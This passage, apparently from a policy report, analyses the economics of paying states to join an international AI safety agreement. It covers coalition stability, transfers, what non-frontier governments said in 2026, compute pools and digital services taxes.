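With only three countries complying, the world gains $11.7 billion a year. If all 100 complied, it would gain $390 billion. Some agreements can keep many more members, but Barrett found that cooperation among all the world's states is sustainable only when the total gains are small. If d is only $1.005 million, for example, all 100 countries have to comply before any comes out ahead. None can then leave without ending the agreement, but the total gain is just $50 million a year. Other models also predict small coalitions. Grabisch and colleagues report that without additional incentives, coalitions usually have two or three members, and that one common set of assumptions allows at most four.

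The coalition of three survives because its members would stop complying if one of them left. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a similar carrot-and-stick mechanism, in which the coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also harms the countries that remain. This threat would not keep small states in an AI agreement. The United States and China would be very unlikely to permit dangerous training again because Kenya had withdrawn, and the Kenyan government would know that.

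### When payments can enlarge a coalition

Transfers between the parties to a deal, which economists call side payments, look like an easy solution. In the example, each of the three members would gain $40 million if a fourth country complied, and the fourth would need $60 million to be as well off inside the agreement as outside. If each member pays $20 million, its net gain after the payment rises from $20 million to $40 million.

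But each payer now has a reason to leave. If one left, the two other payers and the new member would still do better by complying than by abandoning the agreement, so the payer that left would get $120 million without contributing anything. Payments can't remove this incentive because they only redistribute what the coalition earns. The four members earn $240 million together, and would need $480 million to match what each could get by being the only one to leave.

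In *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) give the general condition that the total gains from cooperation must be enough to remove the incentive to free-ride. They note that some earlier models produced larger coalitions by assuming that a core group committed to cooperating before paying others.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett wrote that when a treaty depends on credible enforcement by its own members, compensating payments "by themselves have virtually no effect" on the cooperation it can sustain. His example was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thought payments there had shifted the problem from getting rich countries to reduce their own emissions to getting them to pay for reductions in poor ones. AI profit sharing would likewise make the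 agreement depend on one or two rich states paying every year.

Payments work much better when one country cares far more about safety than the rest. Suppose complying still costs $100 million, and one country values each state's compliance at $500 million while nineteen others value it at $10 million. None of the nineteen would comply without payment, but each would for $90 million. The first country pays them $1.71 billion in total and gets safety worth $9.5 billion. It has no reason to leave, because none of the nineteen would pay in its place, and all of them would stop complying.

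In Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's model, one or two badly affected countries can buy more cooperation when countries differ more in how much damage they suffer. If countries differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments buy very little cooperation, because each new member gives the low-cost countries more reason to withdraw and the money available to keep them does not grow to match.

Their result favors profit sharing if the US government believes that dangerous AI threatens the United States much more than it threatens other countries. The United States has a lot to lose, but it also earns the most from AI development. A US government that considered the danger small would have no reason to share profits, and more worried countries might have to offer it concessions instead.

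### Whose effort safety depends on

In these models, safety depends on the total effort of all countries. For some dangers, it depends instead on the weakest participant or on the leader alone. The table compares these cases for ten hypothetical states, each of which would spend $100 million to comply and gain $200 million from full safety. The last row is for a state that is not the leader.

| Safety depends on | What a state loses by refusing if the other nine comply | Least payment it would accept | Value of its compliance to the other nine |
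|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $20 million | $80 million | $180 million |
| The weakest participant | $200 million | $0 | $1.8 billion |
| The leader alone | $0 | $100 million | $0 |

Incident reporting depends mostly on total effort, since each country's reports add to what everyone knows. A ban on superintelligence depends more on the weakest participant. The MIRI team argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could nullify the sacrifices of all its members. Safety tests on a new American model depend mainly on the leader, and they protect users in every country that buys the model. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states with the means and incentive to supply a public good whatever others do. If the United States and China formed such a group for AI safety, paying the other states to comply would gain them little.

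When safety depends on the weakest participant, a state that refuses to join loses $200 million to save $100 million, so it should join without payment if it trusts the other nine to do the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do. If they are right, inspectors who could reassure each government about the others would help more than cash. Barrett cautioned against taking general comfort from games of this kind, because problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma are especially hard for states to solve.

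Trust would not be enough for a government that doubted the danger altogether. It would see no loss from refusing and would want the full $100 million. The other nine would have reason to pay, since its consent would be worth up to $1.8 billion to them. As training becomes cheaper, more of the risk may depend on the weakest participant, and more governments could be in this position.

### The least acceptable transfer

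The participation condition sets the transfer T, plus the state's own safety gain S and minus its compliance cost C, against its outside option. That option has two parts: a rival's offer, R, and any loss that outsiders suffer, L, such as exclusion from a market or from supplies of chips. The state joins if

T + S − C ≥ R − L,

which means that the least transfer it will accept is

T = C − S + R − L.

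In a hypothetical example with invented figures, compliance costs a country that hosts data centers $300 million a year: $200 million in lost investment, $60 million for inspectors and customs officers, and $40 million in higher prices for certified systems. The country values the safety it gains from joining at $50 million, and a rival offers it $100 million to stay out. If staying out carries no penalty, the smallest transfer it would accept for joining is 300 − 50 + 100 = $350 million. If staying out would lose it $200 million in market or chip access, that figure falls to $150 million.

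If the agreement as a whole made the country $500 million safer, but $450 million of that benefit would come whether or not it signed, then only $50 million would depend on its signing. A diplomat who argued from the full $500 million that the country should join unpaid, and even be grateful, would be overstating what it gains by joining.

The country also has to believe the money will come. *Side Payments in World Politics* argues that side payments in general must be credible to be effective. If the government sees a one-in-five chance each year that the payment will not arrive, it needs a promise of $187.5 million for an expected payment of $150 million.

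Exclusion saves the payer one dollar for each dollar it costs an outsider, so the payer will be tempted to rely on exclusion. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others finding that treaties tend to work better if they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. The MIRI team's proposal would ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries and deny those countries access to supervised chips.

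Exclusion can also make a country accept a bad deal. With a transfer of $150 million, the country in the example loses $100 million by joining (150 + 50 − 300 = −100), and it signs only because staying out is just as bad. The payer would have to provide $250 million to leave it no worse off for joining. Barrett argued that it is acceptable to punish free-riders but not countries with no interest in the problem, and that covering developing countries' compliance costs helped make the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions fair. On that view, the payer should use exclusion to offset the rival's $100 million and pay the other $250 million itself.

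The threat must also be credible, and trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate. A frontier state loses little by refusing to sell chips to a small importer, but its companies would lose major customers if it cut off a large host. In June 2026, the US government showed that it is willing to restrict access to models, even for its partners. Because it did this without any breach of a safety agreement, other governments may doubt that signing one would protect them.

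L depends on what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium, which is how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. If free models improved so much that exclusion cost the country only $50 million, the smallest transfer it would accept would rise from $150 million to $300 million. The same improvement could make the country more dangerous, since it could do more with the models it already had. The payer would then have less leverage to get the country's consent, even though it needed that consent more.

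### How the price rises

A country may be able to bargain for more than the smallest transfer it would accept. Suppose that the agreement cannot work without the country and that the payer values its participation at $1 billion a year. Any payment between the country's minimum of $150 million and $1 billion leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and a government that knows the agreement depends on it may demand the full $1 billion. If the payer needed only one of two similar hosts, it could make them compete and pay little more than $150 million.

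A payer that needs every state to join is in the weakest bargaining position. Ten states like this one would accept a total of $1.5 billion, so a deal is possible if the payer values the complete agreement at $2 billion. But if each state demands the whole $500 million surplus on top of its own $150 million, their demands total $6.5 billion and the agreement fails. The payer could remove each state's power to block the agreement by letting it begin with any nine of the ten. That works for chip inspections in ports if some leakage is tolerable, but not for a ban that a single outsider can defeat.

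The payer may not know the bottom of the range. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* models a treaty as a contract between developed and less developed countries in which each state knows more about its own costs than the others do. A host that would spend $200 million to comply could claim a cost of $300 million, and the payer would struggle to disprove it.

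States do not always use their bargaining power. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries failed to exploit a relatively strong position when they negotiated over payments in the Montreal Protocol. This is one treaty, and governments that have studied it may bargain harder over AI.

A state can also raise the price of its consent. A state with no AI program gives up nothing by promising not to build one. But if it spends $80 million on a data center and announces plans for unsupervised training, it can claim that stopping would cost it another $200 million a year. If it were compensated for that amount, it would recover its spending within months, even if the government never intended to finish the project. Other states would then announce projects of their own, so payments meant to reduce dangerous development would encourage governments to start it.

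*Funding global public goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013) describes President Rafael Correa's 2007 offer to leave the oil under Yasuni National Park in the ground, though Ecuador was entitled to extract it, in return for payment from foreign donors. In 2010, Ecuador and the UN Development Program formed a trust fund for this purpose. Donors gave only a small fraction of what Correa had sought, and he abandoned the plan in 2013. Ecuador's oil was already there, whereas a government can start an AI program in order to be paid to give it up.

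The payer could refuse to compensate states for anything they began after a fixed date. This would discourage invented threats, but it would also reward countries that were reckless before the date and give nothing extra to those that had been careful. Under the MIRI team's draft, a state that started a superintelligence program would face sanctions and possibly sabotage, which would also discourage states from starting one to seek payment. Smaller projects would be harder to deter, since few governments would sabotage a data center that might be used for weather forecasts.

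States that join early may ask for the terms that later ones get. Suppose that forty states sign for $150 million a year each, or $6 billion in total. A forty-first has another supplier of chips, so it would lose nothing by being excluded, and it wants $350 million a year. If the first forty demand the same, adding the new member costs an extra $8.35 billion a year, with $350 million going to the new member and $200 million more to each of the others. A payer that values the new member at $1 billion will turn the new member down.

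The prospect of better terms also gives states a reason to wait. Hoel and Schneider found in a 1997 model that the possibility of a transfer tends to reduce a country's incentive to join. The largest stable coalition was smaller with transfers than without them, unless every country would have joined unpaid. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, who summarize the finding, think the result depends critically on how the model represents the social cost of staying out. In their own model, transfers can also increase membership.

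The payer could promise early joiners that it would match any better offer it made later. They would then lose nothing by signing first, and latecomers would know that each concession to them would cost the payer forty times over. But the payer might then be unable to afford a state it needed. It could instead offer the best terms to the first states to sign and worse terms each year after that. Barrett's 1998 theory requires a threat to survive renegotiation, though, and the threat of worse terms might not. If a pivotal state offered to join in the fifth year, the payer would do better to exceed the schedule than to lose that state, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to sign early.

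## What non-frontier states ask for

No government has yet said what it would want in return for joining a safety agreement. But in autumn 2026, dozens of governments said publicly what they want from AI and from any attempt to control it. Most wanted technology, training or a say in the rules. When they discussed money, they meant aid for building AI capacity, not a share of AI profits.

### Speeches at the UN

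In September, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke most directly about the terms of a slowdown. He told the Security Council on September 23 that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." As Jahangir and Hendrix reported in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026), he was warning that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control access to AI. A ban on large training runs, for example, would apply equally to OpenAI and to a new company in Karachi, but OpenAI would keep its lead and the new company could never catch up. A transfer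 of AI profits could compensate Pakistan for the lost industry, but other countries would still have decided who may have an AI industry.

Several governments asked for more of the technology itself. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed UN fund for AI capacity and pointed out that AI infrastructure needs minerals such as its cobalt. South Africa also brought up Africa's minerals and wanted more processing and technological development to happen on the continent. India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models.

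Other states asked for influence over the rules for AI. Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state must have a chance to shape them, South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in them, and Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

Nigeria and Argentina objected to the emphasis on danger. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that use AI agents, along with tax incentives. Governments that doubt the danger would want an agreement to cover their full costs, and Argentina's would include any investment it might lose by giving up light regulation.

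These speeches are weak evidence of whether governments want cash, because leaders at the General Assembly speak partly to voters at home, and a government that hoped to be paid would have little reason to name a figure before anyone had made an offer. They are better evidence of what governments would raise first in a negotiation.

### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

On September 21, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three requests:

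- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

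The first 22 signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Thirty-two states and the Commission had backed the appeal by November 20, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

Some of the original signatories have a lot to withhold. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centers. They signed without payment, which suggests they see some value in safety for their own sake. But signing committed them to nothing. The Dutch government did not have to restrict ASML's sales, and the Emirates did not have to admit an inspector, so we can infer little from their signatures about what either would charge for doing so.

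The appeal also asks governments to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. It doesn't name a sum or say who should pay.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on November 23. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December,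 so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The proposed framework is much weaker than a safety agreement. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, but that it was not a treaty or regulation. Such a framework places no obligations on states, so a funder could not pay them for complying with it.

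Even so, some of the help requested at Bridgetown would be necessary under a binding agreement. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team cannot reliably report AI incidents, however much it is paid. The payer would have to fund the team first, and could judge the country's compliance only once the team was working.

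Mottley, by contrast, agreed when asked that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. French President Emmanuel Macron also suggested a condition for sellers, who would have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call.

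### The money so far

The main figure under discussion is a $3 billion target for a global fund to help developing countries use AI. Guterres announced the target in New Delhi in February and said it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). Nine months later in Bridgetown, he still described the fund as "proposed" (Verum Signal, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference*, 2026). Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica reported that any government pledged a sum there.

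At its latest pace, NVIDIA earns $3 billion in operating income every three and a half days, but the fund has no claim on that income. A July 2025 UN report on how to pay for AI capacity offered only voluntary options (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). If the full $3 billion arrived and 130 developing countries divided it equally, each would get a one-time payment of about $23 million. The hypothetical country with the lowest acceptable transfer would need $75 million every year, more than three times that amount.

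Private donors have moved faster. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). But a foundation can spend wherever it sees need and has no safety agreement to enforce.

Governments readily endorse sharing in general. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI's promise is best realized only when humanity shares the benefits. The newspaper Dawn reported that the declaration relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives.

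Mottley's remarks on climate money suggest how a small state might respond to a more definite offer. At the closing press conference in Bridgetown, she calculated 10% of the $95 billion that she said nine oil and gas companies had earned in a quarter. She then contrasted the companies' profits with the $20 million that Nepal got from a UN fund after a disaster. Verum Signal rated both figures as overstated, since profits in the quarter she named were lower and Nepal had secured another $20 million from the same fund. Still, the first $20 million was less than 1% of Nepal's estimated recovery needs. A leader who makes this comparison would readily understand an offer of a share in AI profits, but would have good reason to doubt that the full amount would arrive.

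### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Dennis and colleagues divide what frontier states could share into three categories. Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Access to models can mean finished applications, APIs that let other software use a model, or open-source models that anyone can download. Financial proceeds are a portion of company profits or tax revenue, which could reach other countries as cash, shares in companies or payments from a development fund.

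The GPU pools proposed in Bridgetown belong to the first category, and Bangladesh's request for affordable technology belongs mostly to the second. Guterres's fund would hand out money, but the money would come from donors and be spent on building capacity. None of these proposals would give a country a regular share of AI profits to spend as it liked.

Some demands don't fit any of the three categories, because they concern who controls AI. A country can grow richer by using AI without having any influence over how it is built. Dennis and colleagues distinguish the motive of economic growth from that of technological self-determination, and warn that most nations could come to rely on foreign systems with little influence over their development. Sharing benefits addresses the motive of economic growth. Sharing power would mean giving other states votes on the rules, the ability to build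 their own systems or the means to shut off foreign ones.

A transfer encourages compliance only because the payer can stop it, but a government that wants power wants something nobody can withdraw. Each condition attached to the money therefore makes it a worse substitute for power. If Barbados received $20 million a year on condition that it followed rules written in Washington, it would be richer but even more dependent on the United States.

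Cash can replace what a government asks for if the government could buy it with the money. The table applies this test to some of the requests.

| Request | Raised by | Could cash replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and skills | Bangladesh | Yes |
| Affordable use of models | Bangladesh | Yes, while suppliers are willing to sell |
| Model testing and incident reporting | Finland and Norway's appeal | Mostly, though experienced staff are scarce |
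| Regional GPU pools | Bridgetown participants | Only if the exporting state lets the chips go |
| More mineral processing in Africa | South Africa | Partly, since a new plant also needs buyers |
| The right to develop national models | India | No, if the agreement forbids the training |
| An emergency cut-off for foreign models | Barbados | No, the seller has to agree to it |
| A say in the rules | Barbados, South Africa | No |

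Cash works best for requests that an ordinary market can fill and worst for requests about power. The United States, the likely payer, has also been least accommodating on requests about power. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council meeting where Dar spoke that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance."

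The United States could have to pay other countries more if it refuses to share control of a safety agreement. Suppose a government would join for $150 million a year with no say in the rules, or for $100 million a year with a vote on them. The vote is worth $50 million a year to that government. With forty such countries, the United States would pay an extra $2 billion a year to keep sole control. It might think this worth paying if forty votes could weaken the safety rules, but it could also offer smaller concessions. For example, recipients could help run the fund or choose inspectors without voting on which training runs are too dangerous.

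### Computing power without proliferation

The GPU pools are harder to fit into a safety agreement than cash, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 chip, $10 million would buy about 320. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the pool performs 1.28 × 10^17. It would reach 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in

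10^24 ÷ (1.28 × 10^17) ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days.

A pool that cost less than half of one country's equal share of the UN fund could therefore reach the proposed limit within a few months. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after three years the pool could train an equally capable model in just over three days.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose an answer to this conflict. They define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety." This makes safety part of the definition, whereas other schemes might add it later as a restriction. Their framework has three parts: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building,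 and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient states need to have in place.

A regional pool could apply this by sharing time on the chips while keeping the chips in a monitored facility. A health ministry could adapt an existing model to a Caribbean creole, and a weather service could improve its hurricane forecasts. The operator would check who was using the machines and stop any job that approached the training limit. If a member state broke the agreement, the operator could suspend its account, which would be much easier than recovering chips the state owned.

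Someone must still decide which capabilities are dangerous under the arrangement. If American officials decided alone, Pakistan could fairly call the pool another way for the United States to control access. A regional board could share the decision, but its members might be lenient with one another. Non-proliferation also addresses only part of the danger, since a pool too small to train a frontier model can still run a harmful one that someone else has released.

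Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with less risky help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or education. This avoids most of the conflict, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own AI.

### What people would do with the money

Citizens may disagree with their governments about who should receive AI money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, conducted with Windfall Trust. When asked why the world should share AI's benefits, 46% of respondents said AI builds on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the use of their personal data. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common answer in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose it.

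People who see AI as a common inheritance will probably think some of the profits already belong to them. That belief would support governments that consider profit sharing an entitlement.

The answers about delivery are an even bigger problem for a scheme that pays governments. If AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents would want free public services for their community, and only 10% would choose direct cash. Yet when asked how a global AI fund should distribute its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. In the survey, 56% distrusted their government and 27% trusted it, and almost half named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund.

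A safety transfer must go at least partly to the government, because only the government can license data centers and search shipments. The government could keep what it needed for this work and give the rest to its citizens. But if a country of thirty million people received $150 million a year and spent $60 million on inspectors and customs officers, the remaining $90 million would come to $3 per person, and few voters would notice if the payer stopped sending it.

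Respondents also wanted a fund to start where people are poorest, and 64% wanted this even if AI had not caused the poverty. A funder concerned with safety would first pay countries with chips, data centers or skilled researchers, most of which are not poor. Spending the money as these respondents prefer would turn the scheme into aid.

The sample is too small to describe any one country, since 1,041 people in 64 countries is an average of about 16 per country. The organizers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project cautions that the sample was disproportionately urban and digitally engaged, and that the survey is not nationally representative. The questions also concerned a hypothetical wealth fund, and someone who wants cash from such a fund may feel differently about a payment that a foreign government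 can stop.

### American and Chinese offers

Governments can also get some of what they want from the United States or China without joining a safety agreement. American offers consist largely of exports. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials have stressed the strategic value of promoting American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to promote packages of American chips, models and applications, with support that could include loans and loan guarantees. Two months earlier, the United States and the United Arab Emirates had announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

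China puts more emphasis on cooperation with developing countries. In September 2024, it promised them ten training programs and seminars on AI by the end of 2025. It also led the creation of the Shanghai-based organization that 29 countries agreed to found in July 2026. Chinese companies release powerful models that anyone can download. These may be less capable than the best American models, but no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. That protection matters more since June, when the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, though it later restored access.

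The headline value of an offer can greatly overstate the value of a country's outside option. Suppose China lends a government $1 billion for a data center at 4% interest, when commercial banks would charge 9%. The government saves $50 million in interest in the first year, but it still has to repay the $1 billion. To match the offer, a payer would have to provide something worth $50 million for that year.

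China's offer also increases the payment a country would need to join the agreement only if joining would mean giving up the offer. A country can send officials to a Chinese training course and still admit safety inspectors, so the course doesn't increase that payment. But if the agreement banned models from uncertified suppliers and China stayed outside, the country might lose both the cheap data center and the free models, and it would then want compensation for both.

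Having several possible AI suppliers could strengthen a non-frontier state's position, because it would have less to fear from losing one. India told the General Assembly that AI would be part of its partnerships with the Global South, and South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to keep any country from being excluded. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that middle powers can preserve meaningful technological agency by working together.

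The United States and China could weaken these outside options by attaching the same safety duties to their exports. A country that refused the duties would then lose access to both countries' exports, and a Chinese loan would no longer be a reward for staying outside. So far, the two governments have agreed on much less. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents.

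## Digital services taxes and the failed plan to share taxing rights

Many countries want to tax the profit that foreign digital companies earn from their residents. Since 2019, several have tried to do so indirectly with digital services taxes, which apply to large digital companies' local revenue rather than their profit. In 2021, the United States and more than 130 other countries agreed to replace these taxes with Amount A, which would have let countries tax some of the profit directly. The treaty to implement Amount A never took effect, and the United States has since threatened to punish countries that tax digital revenue on their own.

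### Why the old rules missed digital companies

*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the rules for taxing foreign companies to the League of Nations, which produced the first model tax treaties in 1928. Under treaties of this kind, a country may tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. In 1928, a company that sold a lot in France usually needed premises there, but a search company can now sell advertising to French hotels from California.

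Suppose a California company sells $100 million of advertising a year in another country and earns $30 million in profit on those sales. At a 20% tax rate, the country would collect $6 million from a local company with the same profit, but it collects nothing from the California company because the company has no office there. If the country required a local office, the company could still shift most of that office's profit abroad through a license fee. Changing the rule means renegotiating treaties, and the company's home country has to agree.

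A digital services tax avoids both problems. The treaties limit taxes on income, and governments that tax digital revenue argue that the treaties don't cover a tax on revenue. A 3% tax on the $100 million raises $3 million wherever the company keeps its staff and intellectual property, because a license fee reduces profit but not revenue.

The drawback is that the burden on a company depends on its profit margin:

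tax as a share of profit = tax rate ÷ profit margin.

A 3% tax on revenue takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and 60% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. Unless the law makes an exception, a company that loses money must also pay the tax.

### Rates, thresholds and receipts

In 2019, France began taxing the local revenue of companies such as Google and Amazon at 3% (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, Yicai). Most similar taxes apply only to companies whose worldwide and local revenues both exceed set thresholds.

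| Country | Rate | Worldwide threshold | Local threshold | Approximate receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | €750 million | €25 million | €750 million for 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | £500 million | £25 million | £800 million in 2024–25 |
| Austria (online advertising only) | 5% | €750 million | €25 million | €100 million in 2023 |
| Canada (withdrawn in 2025) | 3% | €750 million | C$20 million | None kept |

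Britain exempts the first £25 million of revenue, so an online marketplace with £1 billion of British revenue pays 2% of £975 million, or £19.5 million. The National Audit Office found that 18 corporate groups paid £358 million in the tax's first year, and that five of them paid about 90% of it. Receipts have more than doubled since but are still only about 0.1% of British tax revenue. *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), by the campaign group Tax Justice UK, cites a projection of more than £5 billion over the current Parliament and a Treasury finding that the tax costs very little to run.

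The thresholds spare small companies, but they also mean that American companies pay most of the tax. The US government therefore calls such taxes discriminatory. The governments that levy them reply that the taxes apply to any company above a certain size, whatever its nationality. This is true, but legislators knew that American companies would pay most of the tax.

### Who bears the tax

Companies may pass digital services taxes on to their customers. In 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown in Britain and 5% in Austria. In a 2019 study commissioned by a technology industry group, Deloitte's French tax firm forecast that the companies would bear only about 5% of France's tax, while consumers and the businesses that use the platforms would bear the rest.

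But a surcharge on the bill doesn't establish who bears the tax. If a hotel keeps buying the same advertisements at the same price, it now pays £102 instead of £100 and bears the whole tax. If its budget is fixed at £100, Google still receives £100 but owes the government about £2 of it. Because Google sells most advertisements by auction, lower bids from hotels with fixed budgets would offset some of the surcharge. Both cases probably occur, and the published surcharges cannot show how common each is.

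The tax fails to share rent to the extent that British hotels and their guests pay it, because the British government is then collecting money from its own residents while Google's shareholders keep the rent.

### Subscriptions and model access

Britain's digital services tax covers search engines, online marketplaces and social media. France's covers marketplaces, targeted advertising and the sale of user data. Some AI revenue already falls within these taxes, because Britain's applies to search engines that answer questions with AI and France's could apply to a chatbot that sold targeted advertising. But neither tax was written for a company that charges a monthly fee for a chatbot or bills a bank each time the bank's software uses a model. Tax Justice UK and its co-signatories want Britain to extend its tax to AI companies.

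A few countries have passed broader taxes. India's 2% levy on foreign online sales covered services as well as goods, so it could have applied to AI subscriptions, but India abolished it in August 2024. Kenya treats 10% of a foreign digital company's local sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which amounts to 3% of those sales. Many countries also charge value-added tax on AI subscriptions, but the customer is meant to pay it.

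If a country with 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales taxed them at 3%, it would have collected about $40 million in the third quarter of 2026, when their combined revenue was about $27 billion. Amount A would have yielded nothing from either loss-making company. Britain might not collect much more if it simply added AI to its list. It lets companies with low margins choose a different calculation:

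tax = 0.8 × operating margin × taxable revenue.

The rate under this option is lower than the usual 2% when the margin is below 2.5%, and it is zero for a company whose British business makes a loss. The option protects struggling companies, but it would also exempt a developer that was losing money because of heavy spending on its next model.

### The 2021 bargain

The United States investigated the French tax in 2019 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unfair to American business. It later investigated Britain, India, Austria and several others. In June 2021, it announced tariffs of 25% on about $2 billion of goods from six countries and immediately suspended them to leave time for talks.

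That October, members of the Inclusive Framework, the OECD's forum for tax negotiations, agreed on a global minimum tax and on Amount A, a new taxing right for market countries. Amount A would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. In return, countries would abolish their digital services taxes when the Amount A treaty took effect and introduce no new ones before the end of 2023. The OECD's *Outcome statement on the two pillar solution* (2023) lists both the taxing right and a stop to the spread of digital services taxes.

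Market countries were giving up digital services taxes, which would raise more than Amount A on revenue that both covered. At a corporate tax rate of 20%, Amount A would raise as much as a 3% revenue tax only when a company's profit margin reached 70%, because countries could tax only 25% of the profit above a 10% margin (20% × 25% × (70% − 10%) = 3%). However, Amount A would also cover large companies in most other industries, and countries that accepted it could expect the United States to drop its tariffs.

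France, Britain, Italy, Spain and Austria negotiated separate terms for the waiting period. They could keep collecting their digital services taxes, but a company that had paid more than it would have owed under Amount A would later get a credit for the difference. If France had collected €100 million from a company that would have owed €60 million under Amount A, the company could have subtracted €40 million from its future Amount A bill. In exchange, the United States canceled its planned tariffs. Amount A never took effect, so these governments never had to give the credits.

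Countries without a tax fared worse, because they had promised not to introduce one and received nothing for waiting. Canada tried to protect itself by preparing a tax that would take effect if the treaty was late and apply to revenue from 2022 onward. Canada refused to wait another year when most other members agreed to do so in July 2023.

### A treaty that needed American consent

The OECD published the treaty text in October 2023. Brazil, Colombia and India recorded objections to parts of it, but the rules for entry into force were a bigger obstacle. At least 30 states had to ratify the treaty, and together they had to hold at least 600 of 999 points, which the text allotted largely according to where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points and all the other states together had 513, so the treaty could not take effect unless the United States ratified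 it.

A treaty without the United States could have left American companies paying tax twice on the same profit, and Washington would probably have retaliated on their behalf. The treaty would also have missed about half of the profit that market countries wanted to tax.

US ratification would normally have required 67 of 100 Senate votes, and many Republican senators opposed the deal. The cost to the US Treasury was not the main obstacle. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that Amount A would have reduced federal revenue by about $1.4 billion in 2021, a tiny fraction of the total. The United States would have lost some taxing rights over its own companies but gained some over foreign ones, and part of the profit to be shared was already in low-tax countries. Senators also objected to giving foreign governments new rights over American companies. A transfer of AI profits could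 meet the same resistance even if it cost little.

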